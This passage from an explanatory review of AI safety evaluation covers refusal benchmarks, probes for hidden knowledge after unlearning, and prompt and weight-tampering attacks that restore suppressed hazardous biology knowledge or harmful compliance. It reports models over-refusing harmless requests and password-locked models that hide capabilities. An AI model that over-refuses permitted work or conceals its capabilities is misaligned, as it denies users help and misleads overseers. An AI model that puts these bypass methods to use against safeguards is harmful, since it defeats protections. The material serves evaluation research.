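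| Model | Overall refusal rate (rank) | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J (rank) | J using the 15 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% (1st) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 (13th) | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% (2nd) | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 (7th) | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% (joint 3rd) | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 (4th) | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% (7th) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 (1st) | 0.970 |
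| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% (10th) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 (8th) | 0.922 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but could barely distinguish dual-use prompts from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts than Opus 4.6, and 21 of them were about harmless human proteins. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those.

Grok's first place is less secure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 0.677, and if a model's five answers to a prompt are usually alike, there are effectively only 47 observations of each kind. The gap between the two models is then slightly more than one standard error.

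J also depends on what counts as dangerous. The dual-use prompts describe research that could be legitimate, since a molecule that binds to a toxin might be a treatment for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused few of these prompts but 96% of the plainly harmful ones, so it does badly when J is calculated with the dual-use prompts and very well when it is calculated with the plainly harmful ones. It gave partial help with caveats on 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, which a refusal rate counts the same as full help. Weidener and colleagues did not assess what was in those answers, so their results don't show whether this was good behaviour.

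The refusals may come from filters outside the model. Of the refusals by the four Anthropic models in the test, 99.8% had the same reason label, and Anthropic's interface returned many of them as filtered content. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the refusals as a property of the service, which may include such filters. To the extent that filters produce the refusals, the refusal rate is not evidence of what the model's weights contain.

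Al Hasan and Biswas argue that refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones are effectively independent. Across their 21 models the correlation was −0.032. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in one benchmark and still gave harmful help on 11.7% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did both less than 1% of the time. Those two cases show that frequent refusal doesn't guarantee safety. Independence is harder to establish, because with only 21 models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41 would fit the data. Two judges also barely agree on the measure of harmful help, which would make any real correlation look weaker.

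### When the request is in disguise

Researchers also test refusals by disguising harmful requests, for example in a cipher, to see whether safety training still works. They normally send only harmful requests and count a high refusal rate as a success. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also sent harmless requests in the same disguise. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, replaced some letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, and added a note that the text was encoded. The gap in the table is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, the same calculation as J.

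| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Gap | Disguised: harmful | Disguised: harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 points | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 points | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 points | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 points | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

Llama refused everything in the disguised format, so it looks the safest of the four models on disguised harmful requests alone, though all four look about equally safe. Much of this was a reaction to the note, since Llama also refused 83% of harmless requests when Zhang and colleagues put the same note around ordinary, unaltered text.

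The result depends on the disguise as well as the model. With a different disguise, based on bold mathematical letters, Llama's gap was 18 points. Mistral refused 100% of both kinds of request in that version because it couldn't read them. A perfect refusal rate on harmful requests can therefore come from a model that understands the requests and declines them, or from one that can't read them.

The usual score can also miss real improvement. Tülu 3's developers published the model at successive stages of its safety training. From the first stage to the last, its refusal rate on disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a drop small enough to be chance. Over the same stages, the gap between that rate and its refusal rate on harmless requests grew from 20 to 46 points, because the model refused far fewer harmless requests.

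Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects in their measurements, six of which make models look safer than they are. Two are that they included no harmless requests and no plain-text comparison. Another is that their judge's instructions counted a response as a refusal if it only repeated the request. When they gave the judge only the encoded text, it classed all 1,500 examples as refusals. Two annotators checked a sample of the judge's refusals and classed 63% and 49% of them, after weighting, as echoes or irrelevant replies. Leaving out the echoes barely changed the gaps between the four models, so this problem does not invalidate the comparison.

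One defect made models look less safe. A judge meant to detect successful attacks flagged 61% to 70% of the responses to harmless requests that contained no attack. Zhang and colleagues think errors that make a model look safer are more likely to go uncorrected, because a broken test tends to show no successful attacks, and people don't look for bugs when the results are good.

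## What can probes of a model's internals establish?

A model's intermediate activations may hold information that never reaches its output, and researchers use probes to look for it. A successful probe can be good evidence that a method only hid some knowledge, if there is a suitable model to compare with. Researchers have also taken failed probes as evidence that a method removed the knowledge, but a failed probe is weak evidence of removal.

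### Training and testing a probe

To probe a model on four-choice questions, a researcher runs each question through it and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. The model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe turns the list of activations $h$ into a probability for each letter:

$$p=\text{softmax}(Ah+b).$$

$A$ is a grid of weights with one row per letter, $b$ is a list of four numbers, and softmax turns four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the right letters become probable. For example, with only two activations and two letters, if the rows of $A$ are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and $b$ is zero, activations of (3, 1) give scores of 3 and 1, and probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

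A probe can memorise its training questions. Zephyr-7B has 4,096 activations per layer, so a four-way probe has over 16,000 adjustable numbers, but training on half of the WMDP biology set gives it only about 640 questions. Researchers therefore test the probe on the other half, where guessing scores 25%. They often train one probe per layer and report the best score. If all 32 layers' probes were guessing independently, the best would average between 28% and 29%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so choosing the best layer raises the score by less than that, but a best score of 28% is still weak evidence of knowledge.

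The probe's location in the model matters too. Liu and colleagues, who developed the ECO filter, trained their WMDP probe on the model's output scores. A probe there can't detect an answer that an earlier layer has discarded.

### What a successful probe leaves open

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) probed a model called "Who's Harry Potter". Its developers had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Harry Potter text in which generic words replaced the distinctive ones. Its continuations of passages about the books scored 77% lower for familiarity with them than the original model's.

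Lynch and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of both models, using 1,239 trivia questions with two options each. The probes did equally well on the two models when the wrong option was easy to rule out, but slightly worse on the treated model when it was more plausible. The treated model also answered such questions nearly as well as the original when asked directly, so changing the format was enough to expose much of the knowledge.

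The probes were also more accurate than the original model's own answers. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the model has knowledge it fails to use. But the probes may have learned something from the training questions instead. The easy wrong options had less to do with Harry Potter, so a probe could have picked the right one by topic. Probing a model that had not been trained on the books would show how accurate a probe can be by topic alone.

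A probe may also just be picking up the prompt's wording, since harmful requests tend to contain harmful words and the activations encode those words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests detect anything more. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly did better than predictions based on the words alone. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

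Even if the information is really there, the model may not be using it. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model that can recite texts such as the MIT software licence. They trained a probe to distinguish memorised texts from paraphrases, which gave them a direction $\hat w$ in the activations. They then removed that direction at one layer:

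$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $\hat w$ is (1, 0), removing the component of $h$ along $\hat w$ leaves (0, 4). Before the removal, the probe's accuracy at that layer was 64 points above a baseline, the accuracy of a probe trying to separate two sets of paraphrases the model hadn't memorised. The lead then fell to 16 points, but the model went on reciting. The typical probability it gave each token of a memorised text fell by at most 11%. This shows that reciting didn't depend much on the direction at that layer. It doesn't prove that the model never uses the direction, because later layers partly rebuilt it.

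### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

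$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task, but the network with 1,000 hidden units could memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

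Later papers criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, which makes the control unlike language and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Its probing method scored 74% on a control task, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method learns little by itself. Random labels are easier to memorise when the activations clearly identify each word, so selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe.

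Hewitt and Liang's control doesn't apply directly to hazard questions, because each question appears only once and the probe has no repeated label to memorise. Shuffling the answers in the training half wouldn't help much either. If the right option is usually the longest, a probe could use that pattern with the real answers but not with shuffled ones, so it would look as if it were detecting the model's knowledge.

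A control has to test for the shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether activations from one step of a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Earlier steps help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a step's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, which shows that they detect more than position.

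### Comparing with a model that never learned

A known-removal control checks for many shortcuts at once by running the same probe on a model that never learned the material. If the probe does as well there, its success is no evidence of hidden knowledge. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with image classifiers. They applied several unlearning methods, froze all but the last layer of each network, and trained a new output layer on images of every class, including the forgotten ones. The table gives this probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. The treated networks' own outputs were correct for at most 5.5% of those images.

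| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 10 classes forgotten | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random Label | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
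| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

The probe classified the forgotten classes well even in retrained networks that had never seen them, and on one CIFAR-100 class it did better than on the original network. The features a network learns from the other 99 classes are evidently useful for recognising the missing one, once the probe has labelled examples to train on. Gao and colleagues stress that probes recover near-original accuracy after unlearning, but that alone doesn't show that the unlearning methods hid anything.

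The comparison with retraining is more informative. On CIFAR-10, Random Label and SalUn score 15 points above the retrained network, which suggests that they left much of the targeted information in the model, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ score below it. On one CIFAR-100 class, no method scores above the retrained network. Tiny-ImageNet gives the clearest evidence of suppression, with every method scoring at least 24 points above the retrained network.

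Gao and colleagues also applied Random Label to the output layer alone. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 0% and accuracy on the other classes stayed at 93.4%, even though every earlier layer was the same as in the original network.

The paper proposes a new kind of output layer that lowers the probe's score further, to 31.2% on CIFAR-10 in one case. It counts falling below the retrained network's 77.4% as an improvement, but if removal means matching a network that never saw the class, 31.2% is too low.

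Large language models rarely come with such a control, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models that could serve as one because they were trained from the start on text without material related to biological threats. Researchers could run a WMDP probe on one of these models and on a treated model of similar size. The paper's hypothesis is that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. If so, a control for those behaviours would be harder to make.

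### A planted secret

Rupa and Andy also built a language model small enough to control completely, with four layers and about 800,000 weights. They trained it until it completed one planted sentence with certainty, then applied five published unlearning methods. Four of them cut the probability of the planted ending to about 1 in 8,000 or less, but a probe still distinguished the planted sentence from a control with 100% accuracy after each of the five. In another test, they edited the weights to suppress the ending and then trained the model on it again. After one training step, its probability was back above 90%.

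Both results are weaker than they look. With only one secret, a probe can score 100% by recognising the secret's characters, and Rupa and Andy themselves call that result "saturated by construction". The single training step used the secret itself, so it may have taught the model the secret again. The unedited model, which knew the secret all along, needed two steps by the same measure. When Rupa and Andy trained the edited model on other text, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps.

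A version with nine secrets gives better evidence, because each time the probe had to classify a secret it wasn't trained on. Rupa and Andy trained a second model, the teacher, on the same prompts but with a new random ending each time, so it never memorised any secret. They then trained the first model to imitate the teacher's outputs. The probability that the first model gave to the secrets fell from 98% to about 0.003%, and the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well. At the best layer, the probe scored 92% on the first model and 66% on the teacher. The prompts were the same, so they can't explain the gap. Something from the original training survived in the first model's activations, as it did in the bilingual model that Lee and colleagues trained to imitate one without Korean. However, the experiment used only nine secrets and a tiny model, so it provides limited evidence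 about large models.

A control was just as important in Pythia-70M. Averaged over the layers, the probe beat its baseline by 32 points in the trained model and by 19 points in an untrained copy with random weights. At the last layer, its lead was 24 points in the trained model and slightly negative in the untrained one, so the deeper layers provide better evidence of memorisation.

### When a probe finds nothing

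Li and colleagues probed for WMDP answers after unlearning and found almost nothing, yet Łucki and colleagues later recovered the knowledge from an RMU model without changing its weights. An example with one neuron shows how both can happen. A neuron has a key, which determines when it fires, and a value, which it then adds to the activations. Suppose the neuron's value promotes the right answer to a hazardous question and its key is (2, −1). In the original model, the question produces activations of (3, 1) in an earlier layer, so the neuron receives 6 − 1 = 5 and fires strongly. RMU pushes the activations towards a random target, say (−1, 4). The neuron now receives −2 − 4 = −6 and doesn't fire, so the answer never enters the activations and a probe can't find it there. But the neuron's key and value haven't changed, so it fires again once somebody undoes the disturbance.

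A probe may also miss knowledge because it is the wrong kind of probe. For each earlier layer of a model, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a copy of the output layer to write out forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They then tested it on forgotten questions it hadn't seen. This method recovered much of the forgotten content after RMU, which had looked robust to linear probes.

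In another example, the right answer was 2005. A model treated with a different method, NPO, answered 2004, while the trained copy at layer 28 answered 2005. One correct year could be luck. Each copy in Llama-2-7B also has about 131 million weights, so it can learn a great deal by itself. Running the same test on a model that had never read the source articles would show how much the copy learns this way.

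A probe's results also depend on the prompt. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) probed a model treated with ELM. When they put irrelevant Hindi text before the questions, the probe found knowledge it had missed without that text. In the model treated with RMU, the probe found nothing with either kind of prompt, and they describe RMU as the more robust removal. The recovery by Łucki and colleagues contradicts that description.

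Finally, a very low probe score can still show that information remains in the model. Rupa and Andy's own method trains a model so that memorised texts and their paraphrases look alike along the direction a probe uses. Afterwards, a new probe at the last layer of Pythia-70M got every held-out text wrong. Reversing its answers would give a score of 100%, so an auditor who reported the 0% as complete erasure would be mistaken. Rupa and Andy therefore report whichever is higher, the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy. Because this inflates the scores of useless probes, which would average 66% on seven texts, Rupa and Andy compare the result with scores from shuffled labels.

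### Measuring whether activations scatter

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, try to detect hidden knowledge without training a probe or attacking the model. They write each question about a subject in two versions, one with the real names and one with substitutes, and subtract the activations:

$$\Delta v_i=h(q_i)-h(a_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the original question and $a_i$ the anonymous one. The idea is that if the model knows the subject, the real names shift its activations in a consistent direction, and if it doesn't, the shifts scatter. Peleg and colleagues call this scatter activation fragmentation. To measure it, they divide the questions into ten batches, find each batch's average direction, and compute the average squared distance between those directions. This equals $2-2\bar c$, where $\bar c$ is their average cosine similarity. If $\bar c$ is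 0.8, fragmentation is 0.4, and if $\bar c$ is 0.1, it is 1.8.

In all ten language models tested, fragmentation was higher for 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors than for 96 questions about Harry Potter. The average difference was 1.2.

The shifts may scatter more for TOFU than for Harry Potter for reasons other than the model's knowledge. The Harry Potter questions share one cast of characters, so removing the names makes a similar change each time. TOFU has only 20 questions per author, so 100 questions involve at least five unrelated people, and the shifts might scatter more even in a model with knowledge of them all. Peleg and colleagues got the same result with Star Wars, but that is also a single fictional world. Better comparisons would be questions about a single world invented for the test, or a model never trained on Harry Potter, which Peleg and colleagues consider too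 expensive to train.

They also applied five methods to three models and three subjects to test whether fragmentation after unlearning predicts how well an attack recovers the knowledge. More fragmentation went with less recovery when the attack put examples in the prompt (a rank correlation of −0.51), but these attacks recovered almost nothing from any of the models, so there was little for the measure to predict. Related measures of scatter instead went with more recovery when the attack steered the activations (+0.48) or searched for adversarial text (+0.45).

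Peleg and colleagues suggest using fragmentation as a quick check before running attacks, and treating disrupted activations as grounds for more confidence that the knowledge is gone. The opposite signs make that risky. A method like RMU disrupts activations without removing the knowledge from the weights, so the disruption alone could produce a high fragmentation score.

### Adding a probe to a benchmark

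A probe can distinguish models that a benchmark scores the same. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one of two copies of a model on 1,000 harmful examples, then gave both copies the same safety training. Both then complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers translated the activations during each response into the 20 words those activations most strongly suggested, and had a language model count the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it. The copy with the harmful history had more of these words at all three model sizes, and it became harmful again sooner when the researchers trained both copies on harmful examples.

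The difference was small, at most about 0.1 extra words out of 20 on average, with three training runs per size. The two copies also wrote their own responses, so differences in wording may explain part of it. Even so, a refusal rate would not have shown the difference.

Developers could optimise against any fixed probe included in a benchmark. After Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M against a probe at the last token, a new probe that averaged the activations over all tokens still reached 96%. When they trained against averaged activations, linear probes of those averages at the middle layers fell to about 55%, but the best non-linear probe still reached 79%. A low score on a probe used in training shows mainly that the training worked on that probe. Auditors would need probes that the developer hadn't seen, and would need to run them on a known-removal control as well.

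Even when a probe clearly beats the control, its accuracy doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get the model to write out something the attacker doesn't already know. On a four-choice question, the prompt already contains the right answer, and the probe only has to pick its letter. To train the probe, the researcher also needs access to the activations and hundreds of questions with known answers.

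## What does adversarial elicitation add?

A probe can find an answer in a model's activations even if the model would never write it. Adversarial elicitation is a search for conditions under which the model shows the hidden behaviour. When it succeeds, it gives more direct evidence than a probe that the behaviour remains, because the model produces the answer itself and nobody has to train a separate classifier to read it.

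### Changing the prompt or changing the model

Prompt tests change the model's input but not the model itself. A tester might reword a question, write an encouraging introduction, or have a program search for text that raises the score. Tampering tests change the model's activations while it runs, or change its weights, for instance by deleting some of them or training the model a little further. A model's developer and anyone who downloads it can tamper with it, but chatbot users usually can't.

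A prompt affects the answer only through the activations it produces. A tester who edits the activations can also set them to values that no prompt would produce, so editing can reach hidden abilities that prompts miss. But a test that allows enough changes can also add an ability the model didn't have. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal rule for prompts. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. To test whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

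An elicitation prompt can easily give away the answer by accident. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tried an automated search in which one language model wrote introductions to the questions put to another. They dropped it because the introductions kept hinting at the answers.

### Eight unlearning methods and eleven tests

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompt tests and tampering tests on 65 models. They applied eight methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions during each method's training, and added one model published by another group. Then they tried to restore accuracy on the WMDP biology questions with five prompt tests and six tampering tests. Two of the tampering tests changed activations,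 one deleted weights and three trained the model further. Each test used a single change for all the questions, so it couldn't succeed by pushing the model towards the right letter on a particular question.

RMU was one of the eight methods. Like RMU, representation rerouting, the method behind Circuit Breakers, acts on activations. It pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original direction. ELM trains the model to predict text as if it knew nothing about the subject. TAR trains the model to resist further training by a simulated attacker.

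To rank the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues calculate an unlearning score. Write $A_0$ for the original model's accuracy on the hazard questions, $A$ for the treated model's, and $U_0$ and $U$ for their general usefulness:

$$S=\frac{(A_0-A)-(U_0-U)}{A_0-0.25}.$$

The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses on hazard questions but has lost nothing else scores 1. Usefulness is a weighted average of three benchmarks. MMLU and AGIEval, a set of exam questions, each count for a quarter. MT-Bench, which rates longer written answers, counts for half because it is the only one that measures fluency.

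Representation rerouting cut hazard accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44. Its usefulness was $0.25\times0.61+0.25\times0.44+0.5\times0.76\approx0.64$, which is 0.01 below the original's, so

$$S=\frac{0.44-0.01}{0.45}\approx 0.96.$$

That is close to a perfect score, but it comes entirely from default prompting. Che and colleagues' results also allow a second calculation, which they don't make themselves. If $A_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest accuracy that any tampering test reached, then

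$$\frac{0.70-A_{\text{worst}}}{0.45}$$

is how much of the distance from the original score down to guessing is left after the strongest test. For representation rerouting it is $(0.70-0.66)/0.45\approx 9\%$.

| Method | Default prompting | Best prompt test | Best tampering test | Unlearning score (rank) | Drop left after tampering (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 (1st) | 9% (6th) |
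| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 (2nd) | none (8th) |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 (3rd) | 13% (joint 3rd) |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 (4th) | 29% (2nd) |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 (5th) | 11% (5th) |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 (6th) | 13% (joint 3rd) |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 (7th) | 7% (7th) |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 (8th) | 76% (1st) |

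The two methods with near-perfect unlearning scores drop to sixth and last, and the method with the worst score comes first. Five methods in the middle ended between 64% and 67%, close enough for luck to explain their order. Che and colleagues also picked the version of each model with the highest unlearning score, which may not be the version that resists tampering best. But ELM clearly kept none of its reduction, and RMU kept more than any other method that left the model fluent.

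The best prompt test raised the accuracy of the representation rerouting model by 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. From the prompt tests alone, someone might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

TAR's 76% may reflect real resistance to short bursts of further training, which is what TAR trains for, and not only damage to the model. TAR did make the model useless, since its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12 and it could hardly write fluently. But GradDiff did about as much damage, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, and its hazard accuracy still went back up to 67%.

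Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, build that cost into their measure. They train a model on material meant to restore hazardous knowledge, stop every 100 steps to test it, and multiply two numbers:

$$\text{score at step } t=\big(1-\text{hazard accuracy}\big)\times\text{general accuracy}.$$

They then add up the scores over the whole run. A model with 25% hazard accuracy and 60% general accuracy gets $0.75\times0.6=0.45$, and one that answers nothing correctly gets zero. TAR came last of eleven models, behind several with no special protection. Its first factor, one minus hazard accuracy, averaged 0.917, so its hazard accuracy was about 8%, far below guessing. Most likely it often failed to give a usable answer.

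### How much of the rise was new learning?

In some tests, Che and colleagues trained the models on the subject they were supposed to have lost. Of the nine settings for further training, four used hazardous biology papers from the forget set, four used harmless biology papers and one used Wikipedia text. Since the forget set contains the papers behind the benchmark's questions, a model could have learned some answers from it. The table gives the best result from any setting, so part of the rise may be new learning.

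The harmless papers provide cleaner evidence because they were chosen to exclude the hazardous material. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 passages from them raised hazard accuracy by more than 25 points, which is over 300 more correct answers. The step changed the weights only slightly, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the models.

Che and colleagues describe all this training as at most 16 steps on at most 128 passages, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 passages. The tests still took little compute, whereas their most compute-intensive prompt search ran a model as many as 25,600 times.

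### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests are useful for closed models as well as for models that people can download, because a developer can tamper with its own model to estimate what users might achieve with prompts.

"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" compared two kinds of further training with five prompt tests on 65 models. On 64 of them, the better kind of training elicited at least as much suppressed behaviour as the best prompt test. Further training also matched or beat a private prompt attack on 60 of the models. That attack came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and most of the researchers could not see it. A prompt test can only show that a model can behave at least this badly, whereas tampering with the model, for example by training it further, gives a developer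 a cautious guess at how badly it could behave, including under attacks that don't exist yet.

Milder kinds of tampering distinguished better between models. Where deleting weights or training on Wikipedia text restored more accuracy, prompts usually did too, and this also held for the private attack. Che and colleagues used four other tests to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks. The fit improved from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, when the four included tampering tests.

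The success rates of the five prompt tests had correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so an evaluator who runs all five learns only a little more than from running one. Three numbers per model reproduced 89% of the variation across all eleven tests, and the most important of the three mainly separated further training on biology papers from everything else.

This evidence has important limits. All 65 models come from one original model and nearly all from eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent cases. Five of them did worse under the private attack than under further training. In a separate experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, a commercial attack conducted over several turns of conversation generally did at least as well as tampering. The predictions also carried over poorly to a different test of biological knowledge.

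A cautious estimate can also be much too high. Tampering took representation rerouting to 66%, while prompts took it to 28%. Perhaps a prompt that would reach 66% exists and nobody has found it, or perhaps no prompt could. Che and colleagues' results don't show which is true, and the difference matters a great deal for a closed model.

### Why a failed search proves little

When a test restores a behaviour without supplying it, the behaviour was there. When a test fails, the tester may simply have looked in the wrong place. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 brings out what a model is hiding. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts at random has a chance of

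$$(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.90$$

of finding nothing. Guided searches do much better than random ones, but only if the guidance still works on the treated model. Standard GCG, for example, gets lost in the noise that RMU adds, which is why Łucki and colleagues adapted it.

Diamant and colleagues' August 2026 study illustrates how far a prompt search can be trusted. They extend WMDP with several prompt attacks, including an adapted GCG, and with 100 harmless but closely related questions in each subject. The methods they tested include two variants on earlier ideas: SimNPO, a simplified NPO, and OrthoGrad, which tries to keep forgetting from interfering with what the model should retain. The table gives their results for biology on Llama-3-8B.

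| Method | Default prompting | Best prompt attack | MMLU | Harmless related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO are 1 point apart under default prompting and 32 points apart under adversarial prompting. That is an improvement on the original benchmark, where they would have looked equal. But Diamant and colleagues describe RMU's result as "robust erasure", which prompts alone can't support. Che and colleagues' RMU model, also made from Llama-3-8B, went from 26% to 57% under tampering.

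Diamant and colleagues also attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, and their best prompt attack reached 36.4%. Łucki and colleagues had reached 53.9% with the same general kind of search. Both groups attacked the same model, so the 17.5-point gap must come from differences between their searches.

Nor do low scores on the harmless questions prove that a method destroyed the surrounding knowledge. ELM's version of Zephyr-7B got 28% of them right when asked directly, and 93% after reading other answered questions from the same set. It had evidently kept most of that knowledge and wasn't using it. (The attack scores have a small flaw, too. For SimNPO on Zephyr-7B, the "worst case" is 41.4% and the default score is 45.6%, because the worst case covers only the attacks. It should include default prompting.)

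Failed tampering attacks are also unreliable evidence that a behaviour has been removed. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated attacks that two defences had reportedly survived. One was RepNoise, whose developers had found that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the order of the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates they tried, the most successful of the five attacks left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

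The same thing happened to TAR, whose developers had reported resistance to 28 attacks, some lasting 5,000 steps. When Qi and colleagues repeated the tests, some runs broke it within 1,000 steps. This is another reason to be careful with TAR's 76%, since none of Che and colleagues' tests ran for more than 50 steps.

Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, without concluding that testing is pointless. They compare such claims with the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it.

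Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *TamperBench* how much the effort behind a test matters. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with downloadable weights, trying 40 settings for each pair of model and attack and keeping the most harmful result. A second program scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged may comply with every request without giving useful answers.

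Even with the limit, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them had defences. TAR did best of these, and its highest harmfulness score was 0.12 below the undefended model's. But before any attack, TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues then tuned a defence called Booster to resist a deliberately weak attack. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness after the weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but after a full-strength attack it was at least 0.82. Testing with the weak attack alone would have made the defence look successful. These results all concern refusals. Hossain and colleagues didn't study defences that aim to leave a model without the knowledge, although their software can test those too. Most of their models are also small, with 8 billion weights or fewer.

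### Measuring a search's power

A failed search would be worth more if testers knew how often it finds something that is really there. That is what a known-suppression control is for, and Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models are the standard example. They train a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password, and a weak model when it doesn't. The training data are

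$$\{(x,\,y):y\sim\pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\,y):y\sim\pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\},$$

where $x$ is a problem, $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ are the two models, and $y$ is an answer from one of them. The tester then tries to restore the strong performance without the password. Because the password reveals what the model can do, the result has a clear scale. If a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, a test that reaches 50% has recovered three quarters of what was hidden.

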